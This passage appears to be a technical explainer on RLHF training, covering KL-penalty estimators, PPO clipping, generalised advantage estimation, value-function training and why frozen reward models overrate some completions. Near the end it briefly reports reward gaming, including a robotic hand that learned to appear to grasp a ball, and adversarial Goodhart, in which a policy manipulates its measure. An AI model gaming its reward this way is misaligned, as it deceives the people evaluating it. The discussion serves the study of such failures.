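The sign is wrong because k3 is positive for both completions. The policy writes "no" less often than the reference policy, so k1 rewards it for writing "no". But k3 penalises "no" by 0.58 and "yes" by only 0.10, so the policy learns to write "no" even less often.

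The value for k3 in the loss is 0.30 because its gradient belongs to a different penalty from the one in the formula for R. Shah and colleagues show that, at each token, this gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities. It still draws the policy towards the reference policy.

### How the four combinations behaved in training

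Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics questions. For each question the model wrote five answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and a program compared the final result with the known solution. Instead of PPO they used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average of the other four and needs no value function. They repeated the training at four values of β.

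| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the "yes"/"no" example (true value 0.22) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.22 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.08 | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.30 | stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. When Qwen's training was stable, its accuracy was close to that of a run with no penalty, which is consistent with the k1 term's gradient averaging zero. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed to some degree at every β.

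Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the relative advantage was larger in mathematics (15.9%) than in science (3.7%). Shah and colleagues examined the models' entropy and the KL divergence with the order reversed, but neither explained the difference.

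They also added the penalty to both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. In the small example, k3 then gives the correct value, −0.08 + 0.30 = 0.22. In training with β at 0.1, k3 used this way was as stable as k1 in the reward, and both outperformed k3 in the loss alone.

PPO makes several updates on each batch, so the policy changes after it has written the completions, which makes the gradient less exact. Training with k1 in the reward still remained stable in one run with four updates per batch. Shah and colleagues tested a more extreme case, asynchronous training, in which a Qwen3-4B model learned arithmetic puzzles from completions written by copies of the policy that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old. None of the four combinations has an unbiased gradient here, but two of them, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, kept training stable, while runs with no penalty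 became unstable.

But when the completions came from the current policy, a stronger penalty reduced accuracy, and on a code-reasoning task the run with no penalty did best. That result may not apply to RLHF. A program that checks answers stays accurate however much the policy changes, so there is less need for a penalty than with a learned reward model. The argument about gradients also applies to RLHF, because it doesn't depend on where the score comes from.

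### Later tokens and group normalisation

The "yes" and "no" example has only one token, so it leaves out another difference between the two placements. An early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore their penalties. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, point out that a penalty in the loss ignores this effect because its gradient treats each token separately.

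In the four-token example, token 2 has a log-ratio of −0.2, which gives it a bonus of 0.01. But token 3 has a log-ratio of 1.2, and the log-ratios from token 2 onwards add up to 1.0, so choosing token 2 leads to a net penalty of 0.05. PPO accounts for this because it evaluates each token using all the rewards from that token onwards.

GRPO cannot simply put the penalty in the reward as PPO does, because it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two completions, both correct, with penalties of 0.01 and 0.03. Without the penalties, their rewards are equal and neither has an advantage. With the penalties, the rewards are 0.99 and 0.97, and the division turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. Halving β would halve both the difference and the standard deviation, so the advantages would stay the same.

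Yao and colleagues saw training collapse when they put the penalty into GRPO's reward. Shah and colleagues saw no collapse with k1 in the reward, but they tested it with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out and a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, neither of which divides by the group's standard deviation.

Yao and colleagues propose calculating GRPO's advantages from answer correctness alone and then subtracting, at each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. On mathematics problems, their larger model was more likely to produce a correct answer within 16 attempts when trained this way than when trained with the usual penalty in the loss, and it stayed closer to the reference policy. PPO does not need this correction because it compares the combined reward with the value function's prediction and does not divide by the spread of rewards within a group.

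## How the value function and the clipped update use the reward

In the four-token example, the reward model gives a single score, 1.5, at the end token. PPO still has to determine whether to make each of the four tokens more or less probable. In reinforcement learning, this is called the credit assignment problem.

A simple approach is to give each token its return, the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. The rewards in the example are −0.05, 0.01, −0.06 and 1.50, so the returns are 1.40, 1.45, 1.44 and 1.50. Because these are all positive and nearly equal, every token would become more probable, including any that made the completion worse. Bad tokens would still become less probable eventually, because completions containing them score lower on average, but this would take many samples. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz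 and colleagues, 2015) explains that the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the number of steps, since the effect of each action is mixed with the effects of earlier and later actions.

### Predicting the reward still to come

The value function reduces this noise by supplying an expectation to compare against. Its target at token t is the average return from that point if the policy continues the text in its usual way:

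V_t = average of (reward_t + reward_{t+1} + … + reward_T), given the prompt and the tokens before t

The rewards in this sum include the KL penalties. The network that estimates V_t has the same design as the reward model, but PPO uses the value network's output at every token.

The reward model gives a finished text the same score whichever policy wrote it. The value of an unfinished text is the reward the current policy is expected to get by completing it, so this value rises if the policy learns to complete the text well, even though the reward model is frozen. The value function therefore has to keep training for as long as the policy does.

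Subtracting the prediction from the return does not bias the update. The prediction depends only on the text before the token, so it is the same whichever token the policy picks. Its contribution to the gradient therefore averages to zero, as k1's does when k1 is in the loss.

### From one-step errors to advantages

Suppose the value function predicts 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 just before the four tokens. After each token, the program can compare the old prediction with the reward that arrived plus the new prediction. The difference is the one-step error:

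e_t = reward_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

For token 1, the error is −0.05 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.05. The token incurred a KL penalty of 0.05, but it raised the predicted value by 0.1. Nothing follows the end token, so the next value is zero and the error is 1.50 − 1.3 = 0.20.

The general formula multiplies V_{t+1} by a discount factor, γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Stiennon and colleagues set γ to 1. Lambert writes in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that nearly all RLHF code does the same, because the score applies to the whole completion and there is no principled reason to give early tokens a smaller share of it.

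If the value function were exact, the one-step error would be a correct estimate of the token's advantage on average. A real value function makes mistakes, and they go straight into the one-step error. The opposite extreme is to use the whole return minus the prediction, which is 1.40 − 0.9 = 0.50 for token 1. That estimate is unbiased however poor the value function is, but it contains the luck of every later token. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines the two by adding up the one-step errors with shrinking weights:

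A_t = e_t + λ × e_{t+1} + λ² × e_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, only the token's own error counts, and with λ = 1 the sum equals the whole return minus the prediction. Huang and colleagues used 0.95, a common default. The program works backwards from the end. Token 4 has an advantage of 0.20, token 3 has 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.33, and so on:

| Token | Reward | Value before the token | One-step error (λ = 0) | Advantage (λ = 0.95) | Return minus value (λ = 1) |
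|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.06 | 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 4 (end token) | 1.50 | 1.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

GAE can also be read as an average of estimates over different horizons. For token 1, counting one, two, three or four tokens ahead before relying on a prediction gives estimates of 0.05, 0.16, 0.30 and 0.50. At λ = 0.95, their weights are 0.05, 0.048, 0.045 and 0.857, and the weighted average is again 0.45. In a completion this short, most of the weight is on the four-token estimate, which uses the actual outcome.

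Choosing λ means trading noise against bias. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because using more samples averages out noise but does not remove bias, which can make training settle on a poor policy.

### The clipped objective

The basic policy gradient raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage. It assumes that the current policy wrote the tokens, which is true only for the first update on a batch. PPO makes several updates because sampling text is expensive, so from the second update onwards it is training on text from a slightly older policy. The update ratio corrects for the difference:

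ρ_t = π_θ(token t) / π_old(token t)

Here π_old is the sampling policy, the version that wrote the batch. The ratio is 1 before the first update. Multiplying it by the advantage gives an objective that rises when good tokens become more probable, but nothing in that objective stops the optimiser from pushing the ratio very far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore proposed this objective for each token:

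min(ρ_t × A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Token 3 has an advantage of 0.33. Suppose that after two updates its ratio is 1.3, so its probability has risen from 0.74 to 0.96. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.33 = 0.429 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.33 = 0.396. The minimum is the clipped term, which does not depend on the parameters. Its gradient is therefore zero, and this token no longer contributes to the policy gradient during this batch.

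If the advantage is −0.33, the update pushes the token's probability down, and the relevant limit is 0.8. At a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped term is −0.231 and the clipped term is −0.264. The minimum is again the clipped term, so the gradient is zero.

The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way, for instance because updates for other tokens changed this one as a side effect:

| Advantage | Update ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Effect of the token on the update |
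|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.33 | 1.3 | 0.429 | 0.396 | none |
| +0.33 | 0.7 | 0.231 | 0.264 | raises its probability |
| −0.33 | 0.7 | −0.231 | −0.264 | none |
| −0.33 | 1.3 | −0.429 | −0.396 | lowers its probability |

In the second and fourth rows, the unclipped term is smaller, so the minimum keeps its gradient, which can reverse the mistaken change in the token's probability. With clipping alone, a token whose probability had moved too far in the wrong direction would contribute no gradient to correct it.

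The ratio can still leave the clipping range, because a single large step can overshoot the limit. Clipping then stops the token's own gradient from pushing the ratio further out, but the gradients of other tokens can still do so. The limits are relative to the token's starting probability. A token that started at 0.01 loses its gradient once it passes 0.012, while a token that started above 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2.

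Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested the objective by training small networks from scratch on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the same objective with no clip or penalty averaged −0.39, though a very bad result on one task made that average negative. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, cite later studies on similar tasks in which other implementation choices, not the clip, kept the policy close to its previous version.

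### Distance from the sampling policy and from the reference policy

The clip and the KL penalty both compare the current policy with an older one, and similar names in code often make them harder to tell apart. Lambert warns in the textbook's PPO code that the "old" log-probabilities come from the time of sampling, not necessarily from the reference policy.

| | Clip | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
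| Compares the policy with | the sampling policy | the reference policy |
| That policy changes | with every new batch | never during the run |
| Quantity | update ratio | log-ratio |
| Where it acts | in the objective | in the reward |
| Purpose | keeps each round of updates small | discourages a large total distance |

When the policy samples token 3, the update ratio is exactly 1, but the log-ratio is already 1.2, so the policy is 3.3 times as likely as the reference policy to write that token. If the update ratio then rises to 1.3, the log-ratio rises to about 1.46. At the next batch, the program records new sampling probabilities and the update ratio starts again from 1, but the log-ratio stays at about 1.46.

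The clip therefore doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total. If a token's probability starts at 0.001 and rises by 20% each round, the edge of the clip range, it will be near 1 after 38 rounds. Huang and colleagues trained on a million completions in batches of 512, or about 1,950 rounds. Two of their 1B runs ended at KL divergences of roughly 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model, with the clip set to 0.2 throughout.

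The clip has no effect if the program makes only one update per batch, because the ratio is still 1 when it computes the gradient. The KL penalty then has to restrain the policy without the clip. Lambert reports that this setting is common for language models. Tülu 3 used four passes per batch for its 8B and 70B models, but one for the 405B model to keep training stable. Developers can measure the clip's activity by logging the clip fraction, which is the share of tokens with ratios outside the range. This somewhat overstates the clip's effect, because it includes tokens whose ratios moved the wrong way, and those tokens keep their gradients.

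The RLHF penalty is also easy to confuse with a KL penalty tested in the original PPO paper, which has a coefficient called β. That penalty measures the distance from the sampling policy and is an alternative to the clip. In the robot experiments, its best setting scored 0.74. Colletti and Holzinger prove that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample reproduces the clip's gradient exactly. The coefficient is zero except where the clip removes the gradient, and there it takes the value that cancels the advantage. None of this applies to the RLHF penalty, which measures the distance from the frozen reference policy.

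### Training the value function

The value function learns from the same batch. Its target at each token is the advantage plus the old prediction, which gives 1.35, 1.42, 1.43 and 1.50 for the four tokens. The loss is half the squared difference between the new prediction and the target.

Many implementations also clip the value loss. They limit the new prediction to within 0.2 of the old one, compute the loss with and without that limit, and use the larger of the two. At token 3, the old prediction is 1.1 and the target is 1.43. If the new prediction reaches 1.35, the limit reduces it to 1.30. Because 1.30 is further from the target than 1.35, the limited loss is larger and is the one used. Its gradient is zero because the limited prediction is constant.

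The value clip of 0.2 is the same number as the policy's clip, but it is measured on the scale of the reward, whereas the policy's update ratio has no units. If a developer doubles all the scores, a value clip of 0.2 lets the predictions adapt only half as fast relative to the scores.

PPO code also commonly whitens the advantages before updating the policy, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the four tokens were the entire batch, the advantages 0.45, 0.42, 0.33 and 0.20 would become about 1.0, 0.7, −0.2 and −1.5. The update would then make tokens 3 and 4 less probable, even though they were better than predicted, because their advantages were below the mean. In a real batch of thousands of tokens, the mean is usually much closer to zero. Whitening keeps the size of the updates steady as the spread of rewards changes. It doesn't alter the balance between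 the score and the KL penalty, because the program has already combined them.

### One full iteration

The pseudocode below follows the settings of Huang and colleagues.

```
for each batch of prompts:

    # ONCE PER BATCH: these numbers stay fixed during the updates
    completions = sample from policy
    old_logp    = policy log-probabilities
    ref_logp    = reference policy log-probabilities    # FROZEN network
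    score       = reward model score at the end token   # FROZEN network
    score       = -1 if there is no end token
    old_values  = value function predictions

    reward = -beta * (old_logp - ref_logp)              # every token
    reward[last] += score

    next_value = 0;  next_advantage = 0
    for t from last token back to first:
        error          = reward[t] + next_value - old_values[t]
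        advantage[t]   = error + 0.95 * next_advantage
        next_value     = old_values[t]
        next_advantage = advantage[t]

    target    = advantage + old_values
    advantage = whiten(advantage)

    # FOUR TIMES PER BATCH
    repeat 4 times:
        new_logp = policy log-probabilities             # RECOMPUTED
        values   = value function predictions           # RECOMPUTED
        ratio    = exp(new_logp - old_logp)

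        gain = min(ratio * advantage,
                   clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) * advantage)

        limited = clip(values, old_values - 0.2, old_values + 0.2)
        v_loss  = 0.5 * max((values - target)^2, (limited - target)^2)

        update policy and value function to reduce
            mean(-gain + 0.1 * v_loss)
```

The reward model runs once per batch and never appears in the inner loop.

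### Why the value function is a separate copy of the reward model

Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks to protect what the policy had learned in pretraining.

The value network started with the parameters of the reward model, which had already learned which features of a summary lead to a high score. Huang and colleagues say this gives the policy better gradients early on and reduces unwanted drift.

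However, reward model training sets a target only at the end token, so the model's outputs at earlier tokens are not forecasts of anything. In the summary from Huang and colleagues described earlier, the reward model produces −4.87 after the first token, −1.83 after "alone" and 0.24 after the question mark, and the final score is 0.65. If the value function started with these outputs, and there were no KL penalties and λ were 1, each token's advantage would be the final score minus the output at the previous token. The second token would have an advantage of 5.52, the question mark 2.48 and the end token 0.41. An accurate value function would produce advantages that average zero over the policy's samples. Here they are all positive, and the early tokens get far more credit than the late ones for no good reason.

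Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this bias ruined training on long chains of reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With the usual initialisation, the model's answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell. The checking program's reward did not depend on length, so the researchers looked at the advantages and found that they were higher for earlier tokens.

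They trained the value function before PPO, which stopped the answers from collapsing in length. To do this, they kept the policy fixed, sampled answers from it and trained the value function on the actual returns until its predictions were good. Pretraining for 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150, and they suspected that the value function overfitted at 150.

Summarisation runs can evidently succeed despite the poor start, since Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. both used it and still obtained much better policies. Their completions had around 50 tokens, so the bias had less room to build up, and training could correct the value function.

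### Value functions for long completions

Longer responses also weaken the signal from the score. In GAE, the score's direct contribution to a token's advantage estimate shrinks by a factor of λ for every token in between. At λ = 0.95, the first token of a 53-token summary receives about 7% of the score, but a token 1,000 tokens from the end receives effectively none. The early tokens then depend entirely on the value function's predictions, and the value function's own targets shrink the score in the same way.

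Yuan and colleagues addressed this by using two values of λ. They set it to 1 for the value function's targets, so that every token learns from the actual outcome, and kept it below 1 for the policy's advantages, where noise does more harm. In runs that limited the prompt and answer to about 8,000 tokens in total, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition was as follows:

| Method | AIME accuracy |
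|---|---|
| PPO with the usual settings | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| PPO with value pretraining only | 29.4% |
| PPO with value pretraining and two values of λ | 41.9% |

*VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes for its own reasoning models.

Setting λ to 1 creates a different problem, which Li, Yan and colleagues call value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026). To measure it, they took 64 answers, stopped each at 19 points, and had the policy continue from each point 128 to 256 times. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer is a good estimate of the true value at that point. This share often jumped from one point to the next, for instance after a decisive step in the reasoning, while the value function's predictions barely changed.

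They trace part of the problem to the loss. With λ = 1 and no KL penalty, every token in a completion has the same target, the final reward R. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

average of (V_t − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the completion

The second part penalises differences between the predictions for one completion. With predictions of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 and a target of 1.5, the mean squared error is 0.203, of which 0.022 comes from the spread of the predictions. With unlimited data this penalty would do no harm, because completions that share an opening have different outcomes, and the best prediction for that opening is still its true value. In a finite batch, the penalty favours predictions that stay the same throughout a completion. Neighbouring tokens strengthen this effect because they share nearly all their text, so they push the network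 in nearly the same direction many times over.

Li and colleagues reduced both effects by training the value function at only three or four widely spaced tokens per answer. Across seven mathematics tests, the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain over PPO was only two percentage points. The spacing matters, because training at three randomly placed tokens did slightly worse than ordinary PPO.

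Other recent work finds different problems with value function training. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) examines the practice of discarding completions that hit the length limit. If neither the policy nor the value function trains on them, PPO improves the reward only among completions that finish, and the share that never finish can grow unnoticed. *EasyPPO* drops the unfinished completions from the policy's training but keeps them in the value function's. In summarisation, the fixed score of −1 avoids the problem because both networks still train on those completions. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that ordinary value functions don't reliably improve as they get larger, and replaces them with a model that reasons in text before estimating the value. This improved both the estimates and the final policy.

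These difficulties and the memory cost help explain why methods without a value function have become the default for language models, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes. But *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) concludes that the value function is not an inherent weakness. The paper's recipe limits the value function's predictions to the possible range of rewards, trains them on actual returns and adjusts λ to the completion's length. With one completion per prompt, it matched or beat methods that compare a group of completions.

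It is unclear how much of this carries over to RLHF with a learned reward model. Yuan and colleagues and Li and colleagues used binary rewards and no KL penalty. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* covers only mathematics and rubric-based rewards, and it requires a known reward range, which a Bradley–Terry reward model does not have. The signal should still weaken over long distances, because this depends on λ and the length, regardless of the source of the score.

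### How an error in the score reaches the policy

All these methods help the value function predict the reward more accurately. They cannot show whether the reward model's scores are accurate, because those scores are the value function's only information about quality.

Suppose the completion in the four-token example deserves a score of 0.5, and the reward model gives it 1.5 by mistake. The error of 1.0 enters the reward at the end token, and GAE passes it back with the same weights as any other reward:

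| Token | Advantage with the mistaken score | Advantage with the correct score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 0.42 | −0.48 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.62 |
| 4 (end token) | 0.20 | −0.80 |

The mistaken score leads PPO to make all four tokens more probable, when the correct score would have made them less probable. The value function's targets are also too high, at 1.35 to 1.50 instead of about 0.5.

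If the reward model overrates this kind of completion every time, the value function learns to predict the inflated scores. The advantages of such completions then shrink towards zero, which can look as though the error has gone away. But the value function now predicts about 1.5 for this prompt, so a completion accurately scored at 1.0 has a negative advantage, and PPO makes it less probable.

When the reward model scores a completion too high, the clip only limits how far each round of updates moves the policy in response. The reward model is frozen, so it is likely to score a similar completion too high again in the next batch.

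## Why a frozen reward model becomes inaccurate

A frozen reward model becomes stale when it scores the current policy's completions less accurately than completions like those in its training data. Training fits the reward model to the completions that labelers compared, which came largely from the starting policy. PPO then makes some kinds of completion much more common and others rare. The parameters that best fit the original mix may not be the best for the new one, which is why we expect the scores to become less accurate.

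Scores can also mislead because PPO favours completions that the reward model happens to overrate, and because some labels may have been wrong from the start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the change in the policy's text and the selection of overrated completions as separate problems. The distinction matters because fresh comparisons correct some of these errors much better than others.

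### A length bonus outside its range

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better everywhere.

Suppose the starting policy writes answers of 50 to 150 tokens, and true quality is 1 − ((length − 200)/100)², which peaks at 200 tokens. The reward model can learn only a fixed bonus per token. Labelers compare answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bonus that best fits these comparisons is about 0.02 per token. With the score set to zero at 100 tokens, the results are:

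| Length in tokens | In the training data | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | −1.25 | −1 |
| 100 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| 200 | no | 1.00 | 2 |
| 300 | no | 0 | 4 |
| 400 | no | −3.00 | 6 |

The reward model ranks answers of all the training lengths correctly, so a test on held-out answers from the starting policy would find no problem. Moving to 200 tokens does improve the answer, but by less than the score implies. Beyond 200 tokens, every extra token raises the score and lowers the quality. At 300 tokens the score is 4, but the answer is no better than one of 100 tokens. Researchers call it overoptimization when further training raises the score while true quality stalls or falls.

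*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that trained policies can write longer outputs than their training data contained. The reasoning model *MiniMax-M1* (2025) was trained with a generative reward model that preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Its developers tried more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the architecture, but fixes made before reinforcement learning often failed once it began. They then monitored length bias throughout training.

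### One best fit for each policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the argument formally. Let L(φ; π) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters φ on pairs of completions from policy π. Each policy has its own best parameters:

φ_start = the φ that minimises L(φ; π_ref)

φ_now = the φ that minimises L(φ; π_θ)

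Since φ_now is the best possible choice for the current policy, φ_start can't do better on that policy's text:

L(φ_start; π_θ) ≥ L(φ_now; π_θ)

In the length example, φ is the bonus per token, and φ_start is about 0.02. If labelers instead compare answers of 200, 300 and 400 tokens from the current policy, the best φ is about −0.018. A million more comparisons of the starting policy's answers would only give a more precise estimate of 0.02, which has the wrong sign for the current policy.

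Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it doesn't approach the right value, even with unlimited data. PPO computes its advantages from the scores, so its gradient generally becomes inconsistent too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

The two losses are equal at the start of PPO, when the policy and the reference policy are identical. They can stay equal later if the same parameters are best for both policies. This depends on the model class, the set of scoring functions the network can represent. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human judgment generally lies outside this set.

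### When the argument fails

Suppose the reward model in the length example can also learn a term for length squared. It can then represent the true quality curve. The comparisons show that quality rises by 1.25 from 50 to 100 tokens and by 0.75 from 100 to 150, so each gain is 0.5 smaller than the last. Continuing this pattern gives changes of 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75 over the next three 50-token steps, which correctly puts quality at 1.00 at 200 tokens and 0 at 300. The same parameters are best for both policies, and the reward model remains accurate on text that no labeler saw.

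*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for parametric models. If the model class contains the true model and certain technical conditions hold, fitting the old data by maximum likelihood is as good for the new inputs as any other method, up to a constant factor. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is a form of maximum likelihood. The paper also proves that when the model class does not contain the true model, the fit can remain wrong even with unlimited data.

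Even with the right model class, a larger shift requires more data. In one of their examples, a logistic regression, the error bound is proportional to (d + r²)/n, where d is the number of features, r is the distance the inputs have moved and n is the number of labelled examples. With 100 features and a shift of 30, d + r² is 1,000, compared with 100 without a shift, so achieving the same bound requires ten times as many labelled examples. This example is close to reward modelling because a Bradley–Terry model with a linear head on fixed features is a logistic regression on the difference between two completions' features.

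In the length example, suppose labelers happen to prefer 150 tokens to 100 in 69% of comparisons instead of the expected 68%. The estimated gain is then 0.80 instead of 0.75. Extending the curve to 400 tokens gives −1.95 instead of −3.00, so an error of 0.05 inside the training range becomes an error of 1.05 outside it.

A reward model can be very inaccurate for completions that labelers rarely compared. If labelers compare a completion only once and it happens to win, maximum likelihood can give it a very high score. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a policy that always picks the completion with the highest fitted score. Even if the true reward is in the model class, at every sample size above one there are cases in which this policy's expected reward is at least 0.1 below the best possible.

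The frozen reward model therefore stays accurate if its model class contains the true reward and it was trained on enough comparisons covering what the policy will write. Ge and colleagues argue that large networks are expressive enough to nearly meet the first condition. But a larger network doesn't remove the limits of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each completion a single number.

For example, suppose three equal groups of labelers rank three answers in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the labelers prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. If the training data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, the best-fitting reward model matches both exactly by scoring A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that 80% prefer A to C, when only a third do. More labels for the same two pairs would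 not change the prediction.

### Low training error and a bad policy

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a limit on how wrong the scores can be after the policy has moved. For rewards between 0 and 1:

size of the average error on the policy's text ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training text)

The coverage coefficient C measures how much more often the policy produces some completions than they occurred in training. Each completion has a ratio, which is its probability under the policy divided by its probability in the training distribution. C is the square root of the average squared ratio over the training distribution. It is 1 when the two distributions are identical.

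Suppose one kind of completion makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training distribution, and the reward model scores it 1 when the correct score is 0 but scores everything else correctly. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01. A dataset the size of Stiennon and colleagues', which has about 130,000 summaries counting both sides of each comparison, would contain about 13 such completions, so the fault would barely change overall accuracy.

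If PPO then increases this kind of completion to half of the policy's output, the average error becomes 0.5. C is about 50, so the bound is also 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the relative probabilities of all other completions stay the same, the KL divergence is about 1.6 nats, which is below the targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used.

According to Ackermann and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model with low training error can still lead to a policy with high regret when the distribution shifts. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. This doesn't mean that every accurate reward model produces a bad policy, but PPO moves the policy towards high scores, including mistaken ones.

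### Selection of overrated completions

PPO can make the average score misleading without producing any new kind of text. Suppose the starting policy writes three equally good completions, each a third of the time. The reward model scores one 0.5 too high, one 0.5 too low and one correctly, so its average error is zero.

With β at 0.5, the policy that best balances the score against the KL penalty gives the three completions probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the average error is +0.29. With β at 0.05, the policy generates the overrated completion almost every time, and the average error is +0.5. The average error rises even though the reward model's error on each completion stays the same.

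The same effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse or optimizer's curse, occurs wherever people choose the best of several noisy measurements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example in which a proposed change to an AI system makes it worse by an amount e, and the measurement has normally distributed noise with standard deviation e. The measurement is correct on average, but if developers accept the change only when the measured effect is positive, an accepted change looks better than it is by an average of 1.53e.

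Gao and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use a classification that Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018. In regressional Goodhart, the score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality at a given score is:

expected quality = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

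If the variances are equal, a completion with a score of 2 has an expected quality of 1, and one with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. Expected quality still rises with the score, but only half as much. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality eventually fell, so they reason that either the noise had a different distribution or another form of Goodhart's law was involved.

They mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy into a region where score and quality are related differently. The length example is one case. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

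The errors may instead have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the effect of keeping only completions that score above a very high threshold, when errors are independent of quality. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of those completions falls back to the average for all completions, because an enormous score nearly always comes from an enormous error. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that sufficiently heavy tails can even make score and quality negatively correlated among the top scores.

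Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. This makes heavy-tailed noise a less likely explanation for falling quality, though they also doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

The classification has two more categories. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For instance, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because they considered their models too weak to do it.

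### Labels that were wrong from the start

A reward model can predict labelers' choices perfectly and still give bad scores if labelers choose the wrong answers. Gao and colleagues describe this as a separate source of overoptimization and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. Their experiments can't show this problem because they define the truth as the scores of a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judgment.

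Random labelling mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, but systematic ones do not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a consistent bias enters the reward model's scores. The policy that best balances the score against the KL penalty then amplifies this bias, as it does any difference in score.

For example, suppose two completions are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but labelers choose the more confident one 55% of the time. The reward model then scores the confident completion 0.20 higher, and with β at 0.05, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward writes it 55 times as often as the other. This error exists before PPO begins, so it doesn't make the reward model stale, but its effect grows as the policy changes.

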